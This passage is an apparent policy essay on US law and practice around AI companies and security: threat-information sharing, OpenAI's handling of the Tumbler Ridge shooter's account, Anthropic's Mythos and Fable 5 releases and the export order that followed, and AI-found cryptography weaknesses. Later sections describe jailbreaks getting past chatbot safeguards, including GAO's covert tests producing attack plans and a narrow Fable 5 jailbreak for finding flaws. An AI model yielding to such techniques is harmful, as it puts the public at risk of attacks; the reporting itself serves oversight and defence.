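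The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA, which has the same initials) lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, even when other laws, including the Stored Communications Act, would forbid it. Indicators include malicious code, signs of an attacker's methods, and software flaws. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

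Suppose an investigator finds a user attacking a hospital's network with a chatbot's help. She could share the malware, the address of the server that controls it, and probably the prompts containing the attack commands, but she would have to leave out the user's questions about his divorce.

The act protects companies that follow its procedures from lawsuits over sharing information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists further safeguards on disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. But the act defines a threat as something that could harm an information system, and it excludes conduct that merely breaks a consumer service's terms. It therefore doesn't help an investigator who has found a foreign propaganda campaign. She can publish her conclusions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but passing the underlying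 conversations to an agency is legally riskier.

Congress has repeatedly let the protections lapse and then revived them. They first expired on September 30, 2025, and an extension late that year kept them in force until January 30, 2026. On February 3 President Trump signed another extension, retroactive to the original expiry, that ran until the end of September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap now keeps them in force until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing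 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Sharing remains legal during a lapse. After the first one, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that the act's protections covered only what companies had shared before it. The uncertainty is still a problem, because a lawyer deciding today can't count on Congress to renew the law retroactively. If Anthropic had detected the Chinese hacking campaign of September 2025 three weeks later, it would have had to decide what to tell the authorities while the protections were suspended.

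### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If an AI company reads a user's conversations under its own rules and lawfully reports a crime, prosecutors can normally use what it found. If it searches on the government's behalf, a court may treat it as the government's agent, and the search may then need a warrant.

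The leading case is *United States v. Ackerman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016 in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. AOL's automatic filter had recognised one of four images attached to an email as known child sexual abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The court held that the centre was a governmental entity because federal law gave it special powers and duties, and that even if it wasn't, it had acted as the government's agent. The centre had conducted its own search without a warrant by opening material that AOL's filter had not examined. Courts later allowed the evidence because they found that the people involved had acted in good faith.

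The court did not find that AOL was a government agent. Other appeals courts have held that companies that scan for their own business reasons remain private parties, even though the law requires them to report any abuse material they find. Courts typically ask whether the government knew about the search and encouraged or accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the police or pursue its own ends.

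Closer liaison between agencies and AI companies makes both questions harder to answer in the company's favour. In the liaison office described earlier, an intelligence officer and a cleared employee write a lead for the company's investigators. If they write only that a hacking group is using the product and pays in a certain way, the company can decide for itself whether to look, as it would after a tip from a rival. If the officer asks for a search of particular accounts, wants to see the results and then suggests another search, the investigators are starting to do the agency's work. A company that fears losing government contracts if it refuses would also find it harder to show that it acted freely.

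This would seldom help a foreign hacker. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner with no substantial ties to the United States against a search abroad, and the same reasoning probably leaves most foreign hackers unprotected. Americans whose accounts happen to match a lead have the most at stake, along with prosecutors who later want to charge an American accomplice. The company can reduce the risk by searching only under rules it would apply to any tip and by recording its own reason for each search. If the agency wants more than those rules allow, it should get a court order.

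### The clearinghouse for software flaws

A company can report a software flaw without identifying any user, which avoids most of these problems. In section 2(d) of his June 2, 2026, order, the president gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that officials did not specify at the launch which agency would run it day to day or how they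 would protect sensitive data.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse takes in reports of software flaws, many of them found with AI, through a Carnegie Mellon University platform called VINCE. The platform's software analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the university's CERT Coordination Center. Analysts there can work with the maker of the flawed product on a repair before anyone publishes the flaw, but Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. The White House promised defenders in government and industry "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

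The clearinghouse had begun taking in reports by the time of the launch, but there is little evidence yet that it works. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that its value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also called a central store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", and urged the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor would rather restore CISA's staff, because Congress had already given that agency the job. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, was more positive about one part of the plan, and thought the government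 had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they could do about it.

Companies may also hesitate to contribute. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank reporting its weaknesses could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 act protects reports of flaws that follow its procedures, which is another reason its expiry date matters.

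Gold Eagle could be useful when a company catches users who are collecting flaws, like the hackers in Changsha whom Anthropic exposed. The company could send the flaws to the clearinghouse without saying who found them. But Gold Eagle doesn't help the company decide whether to report the hackers.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented decision about whether to report a user concerns a crime that involved no state. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 others wounded. When deciding whether to report the shooter, OpenAI's staff had faced the same difficulty as an investigator watching a suspected foreign agent. They could see only what the user had typed, they didn't know what the authorities knew, and no law specified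 how sure they had to be before calling.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Israel National News, she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Some employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone.

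OpenAI required much more evidence to refer a user to the police than to ban one. It could ban a user for breaking its policy, but it called the police only over an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning by the suspect. Its threshold was stricter than the emergency exception in US law, which doesn't use the word "imminent". Under that exception, OpenAI could probably have told the FBI if its staff had honestly believed the danger was urgent.

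The police had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. An officer who knew this might have read the conversations very differently from a reviewer at OpenAI. The province claims in a lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is possible but hard to prove, since eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police had already intervened without preventing it.

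People also dispute who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, and that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and said the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is true, it supports the worry that a company's commercial interests affect what it reports. If Kwon is right, people whose job was to assess such threats made a difficult judgement that turned out badly.

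### What the company and the government changed

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026) explained that the company had loosened its referral criteria several months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

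OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that the shooter had opened a second account, which it found only after the police had named her. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. Hacking groups that come back under new names exploit the same weakness in detection.

Solomon then said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standards and report any that met them. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia still sued in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to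 share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would give OpenAI a legal ground for refusing, because the emergency was over.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The bill's text, from the Parliament of Canada, is more detailed about social media services, which would have to tell the commission what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying police of a risk to life, how often they did so and which forces they told. The published version of this information would leave out the circumstances of each case. These provisions would not set the thresholds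 themselves.

### Privacy and warning

Many officials want firmer rules. The Logic reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. In September, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). They argue that a company shouldn't be free to keep a threat to itself once it has judged the threat serious enough for a ban. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except "the same people who make money from it".

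Civil liberties groups object most strongly to the monitoring that such rules would require. Section 51 of Bill C-34 would make chatbot services interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a company can find these conversations only by scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees little difference when the service is a chatbot. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says that calling the police is a last resort, and that lawmakers should pay more attention to how companies design their products.

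The objection to monitoring is weaker for OpenAI, which already scans conversations, than for a service that promises not to keep them. For OpenAI's users, the more important question is how many innocent people a lower threshold would bring to police attention. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack, and a system catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the rest. It would also flag about 50,000 harmless people, so fewer than 2% of the flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but they will have to distinguish attackers from novelists and teenagers who are venting.

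In the United States, a legal duty to search could also defeat its own purpose. Courts have treated AOL and similar companies as private actors partly because the law requires them to report abuse material but not to look for it. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation for threats, defendants would have a good argument that the companies were acting as the government's agents. A duty to report threats a company has already found would carry much less of this risk.

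Such a duty would work better for threats to life than for suspected state operations. If a company wrongly reports a harmless teenager to the police, an officer who visits can often correct the mistake the same day. But a foreign student wrongly reported to an intelligence agency may never find out, and the agency may keep the report for years. Companies should therefore require stronger evidence before reporting someone as a foreign agent than before reporting a threat to kill, unless lives are also at risk. They could publish both thresholds and the yearly number of referrals without revealing any individual case. Bill C-34 would require social media services to publish similar information about threats to life.

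## Whether companies judge the security risks of a release well

Staff who decide whether to release a model have to predict what millions of strangers will do with it, whereas staff who decide whether to report a user judge one person at a time. Withdrawing a model later also doesn't undo the harm. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have judged their models' abilities fairly well, but their safeguards were less dependable. The government intervened in two releases that year, but it has not shown that it had secret information that would have changed either company's decision.

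### How a company reaches a decision

The leading companies have safety policies that list the dangers they test for and the model abilities that would require stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the public report on that model's abilities and risks, describes how staff apply such a policy.

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, like some that developers give CAISI. Staff use automated tests, trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help, and the opinions of outside experts. They compare the results with the policy's thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for example, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher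 threshold covers new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. The policy also covers models that act against their developers' wishes and models that dramatically speed up research.

Anthropic can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it considers the safeguards strong enough. These include classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and can block dangerous ones. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment on the risk.

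In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to put less weight on individual thresholds and more on an overall assessment. This leaves more to staff's judgement, and models are getting harder to judge. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the objective tests that staff could no longer learn much from them. They relied more on trends and on colleagues' impressions, which Anthropic calls "inherently subjective". Anthropic also disclosed that, late in the process, staff discovered oversights that had put them at risk of underestimating the model. Even people with full access to a model can therefore be unsure what it can do.

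Anthropic tested for hacking by users separately from the risks it assessed under its policy. It says the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it made its most important release decision of the year outside its formal rules.

### What company staff can't know

Tests can show that a model finds flaws in software. The harm from releasing it also depends on what attackers can already do and how exposed their targets are, and governments keep some of that information secret.

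Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in common networking software. If a foreign intelligence service already has a stockpile of similar flaws, the model adds little to what that service can do, though it may add a lot to what criminals can do. If an American weapons system secretly depends on the same software, a release could be much more harmful than company staff would guess. A US agency might even be using the flaw to spy and prefer that nobody repaired it. A release manager without a clearance can't find out any of this, and one with a clearance would find out only if an agency decided that she needed to know.

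In the best public example, an unnamed official told the Associated Press in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests the company ran with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had said at a hearing that the tool broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean the model could exploit it in that time, according to AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*.

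This finding required both Anthropic's model and access to those systems, which only the government could grant. It was consistent with Anthropic's own tests, which had already persuaded the company that the model was dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. They found that, with little human help, it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

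The British AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software, 1,507 tasks | 83% | 67% | Anthropic |
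| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 22 steps | 16 steps | AISI |
| Full takeovers of the network in ten attempts | 3 | 0 | AISI |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A month later, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

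One of Anthropic's own results should be read with more caution. Staff gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into attacks. It did this very reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had managed it only twice in several hundred attempts. But almost all of the new model's successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

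#### Who could use it

Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their contracts limited them to cybersecurity work. The company monitored what they did but did not block risky requests, because defenders often need to ask the same things as attackers. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

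All eleven named partners were American, and a hospital or a small foreign utility depended on its suppliers being on the list. The British defence think tank RUSI objects to this way of granting access, whether a company or a government does it. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, "on what published criteria", and what an excluded organisation can do.

Anthropic was better at judging the model's danger than at restricting access to it. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, reports that a small group in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement.

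#### How the government reacted

Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior officials, including some at CISA, on its new model's offensive and defensive abilities (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). The meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement", according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Banks that weren't invited learned about it from the press.

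The administration also wanted the model for its own use, and officials were seeking wider access by the time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House on April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). At the end of the month, they told the company they opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access. One reason, the Wall Street Journal reported, was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use. That is more a customer's complaint than a security judgement, and better intelligence about foreign hackers would not have settled it.

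In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

#### Whether better-informed people would have decided differently

People with access to classified information would probably also have kept Mythos Preview from the public. The known results of later tests on government systems made the model look more dangerous. People with that access might, however, have chosen different partners, since agencies know which obscure suppliers their sensitive systems depend on.

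A better criticism of Anthropic is that withholding the model gained little time. About a month after the announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the withheld model's abilities. In June more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but accepted that there was "some truth" in the warning.

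Even a month can help defenders who are finding thousands of flaws, provided they can fix them as fast as they find them. Anthropic also could not have known in early April exactly when a competitor would catch up. Its decision looks sound given what it knew then.

### The export order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic launched two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic added the safeguards because it did not consider Mythos 5 safe for general use. Anyone who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos 5, and the dispute that followed was about how far somebody had got.

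Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). His letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

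#### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The explanation came from news reports. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials, reportedly including Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem.

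RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reported that Amazon's findings had made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. The worry was reasonable in principle, because Chinese hackers had misused an earlier Claude model the year before, and a stronger model without working safeguards would have been more useful to them.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

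Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would bypass the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. Before the launch, its staff, outside firms, the British institute and the US government had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised that the safeguards were perfect. It planned to catch successful jailbreaks by monitoring use, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to do so, although some customers disliked this. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

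Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and set by law.

#### Who was right

The security risk from the jailbreak depends on whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Most of the specialists who spoke publicly thought it didn't. Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. The experts' letter argued that the order could help America's adversaries by taking good tools away from defenders. Many of the signatories regularly used competing models for security work, so they were well placed to compare them.

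The way the government ended the restrictions makes it less likely, though still possible, that it had secret information that would change this assessment. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 after his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of the model ending up in the wrong hands (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had worked with agencies and Amazon on a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier might also block more of the harmless requests.

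If officials had known of a broad foreign threat, a filter against one technique would hardly have satisfied them. If they had instead known that Chinese hackers were using that technique, the most useful step would have been to tell Anthropic, which could have searched its records for the hackers and started on the filter at once.

Government officials were the ones who needed better information here, and with it they would probably have decided differently. If they had understood how narrow the jailbreak was, they could have asked for a repair and kept the order in reserve. The US government had also helped test Fable before the launch, so either its testers missed the problem or the people who wrote the order gave little weight to what the testers found.

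Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of its own safeguards, since it lost business every day Fable was offline. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. SecurityBrief reported that Anthropic had started developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is. If the scale had already existed, the two sides could at least have argued about a specific score.

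Congress knew no more than the public about what would end the shutdown. On June 18, lawmakers asked the Commerce Department which criteria it would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the crisis had passed after 18 days but that the terms on which it ended "warrant careful scrutiny".

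### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its own restrictions on June 26, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. At the administration's request, OpenAI would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name them. The company did not think this kind of government approval should become "the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It called the arrangement temporary and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

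OpenAI's own tests did not show a need for such a tight limit. The company said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. But the company admitted that it might not have foreseen every risk, especially if someone combined the model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing the model in phases.

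It is therefore hard to separate OpenAI's caution from its wish to cooperate. The company has staged releases since 2019, when it published GPT-2, a much weaker model, in steps, and it already had special access levels for security work with GPT-5.5. It might have limited GPT-5.6 in some way without being asked, but it seems unlikely that it would have let officials approve each customer. Two weeks earlier, the same administration had forced a competitor's models offline with ninety minutes' notice, and OpenAI would have had that in mind.

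It is even less clear what the government knew. Officials had worried about AI and hacking since Anthropic's warning in April, but they gave no specific reason for limiting this model. They had not finished the framework for the voluntary reviews that the president had ordered on June 2. Representative Lori Trahan described the result as "No law. No process. No oversight." Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot judge whether someone at OpenAI with a security clearance would have agreed with the request or opposed it.

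The government could have improved on OpenAI's judgement by choosing better customers. Its agencies know which power companies and software suppliers foreign hackers target, and could have put those first. Because OpenAI kept the customer list private, outsiders can't tell whether officials used that knowledge.

The policy was close to what Anthropic had done voluntarily in April, when it gave defenders the strongest hacking model before everyone else. By the end of June, the companies and the administration broadly agreed that this made sense for some models, but disagreed about who should choose the defenders and how long everyone else should wait.

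### A government test of chatbot safeguards

A company that releases a powerful model to the public is betting that its safeguards will work. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators tested whether the safeguards of ordinary chatbots could stop someone from planning an attack. They published the results that November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

GAO picked the four most-used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid. The investigators did not tell the companies about the tests. When a chatbot refused one of their prompts, they tried common techniques for getting around its safeguards. They then checked the answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

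All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them. GAO identified the chatbots only by letter, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, and they had released newer models. GAO did its work in the spring, before Fable 5 existed, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards were more effective than earlier ones. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) also reports that investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot. A single run can show that a safeguard can fail, but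 not how often it fails or which company's safeguards are best.

Even so, four failures out of four are unlikely to be bad luck, particularly because the investigators used well-known methods. A company that tests its safeguards properly should have found the same weaknesses first.

The companies' priorities may be part of the explanation, since a procedure designed around catastrophic weapons can give too little attention to ordinary bombs. Anthropic's safety policy is about catastrophes, so the weapons the company assessed under it for Mythos Preview were chemical and biological. Anthropic tests separately whether its models refuse other violent requests, but those tests don't decide whether a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds.

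Clearances would not have helped much with this. GAO's investigators checked the bombing plans with the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, and any of the four companies could have done the same.

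## The 2026 cryptography findings and the question of secrecy

Company staff sometimes discover something dangerous that is unrelated to a user or a release. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which reportedly asked them to stop looking for more. The NSA is now said to be considering a rule that would require people in the AI industry to hold clearances for such work.

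When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check that the bank's site is genuine. To break this protection, an attacker has to solve a mathematical problem that seems to be extremely hard. For RSA, an older method, the problem is finding the large prime factors of a number. For elliptic-curve cryptography, it is finding how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might find a way to solve them.

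A large quantum computer could solve both problems. NIST has therefore been publishing replacements, known as post-quantum standards, since 2024. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Switching to the new standards takes years, partly because some equipment has built-in cryptography that can't be changed.

### What the companies and agencies have confirmed

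On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described their findings in a joint statement. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so they are not programming errors that a patch could correct. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies have limited access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

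Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the owners of national security systems to speed up the same transition. It told them that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a statement the same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster transition.

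The clearest support from outside the United States came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid".

Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms, so outside experts have tried to guess. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that it doesn't approve for national security systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't describe these methods as broken and suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that someone may have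 found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

Cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack on it is substantially faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry the attack out. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take more than ten trillion years. An attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster but would still take 40,000 years, while one of 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. These figures are illustrative, but they show why readers can learn little about the danger from a report that a curve is "broken" unless it says how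 many steps the attack takes.

### What unnamed people have told reporters

Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a research pause in the joint statement. Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from unnamed people. On December 6, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The same day, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the administration had been holding private talks since the summer.

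| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Companies and the administration discuss the progress in private | No named source (VandeHei) |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source (Geo News) |
| November | Google brings its research almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources (Geo News) |
| By November 30 | OpenAI holds back from possible breakthroughs | The Information, cited by Geo News |
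| December 2 | The government warns the public | ONCD, NSA, and CISA, on the record |
| December 3 | NIST promises a faster timetable for retiring older standards | NIST, on the record |
| December 5 | The two companies confirm that they made the discoveries | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |

The accounts differ on timing, and VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dated the order to the week of the public warning, which doesn't fit a pause at Anthropic in October. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier. The earlier dates seem more likely because two news organisations with their own sources support them, but no company has confirmed any of the dates.

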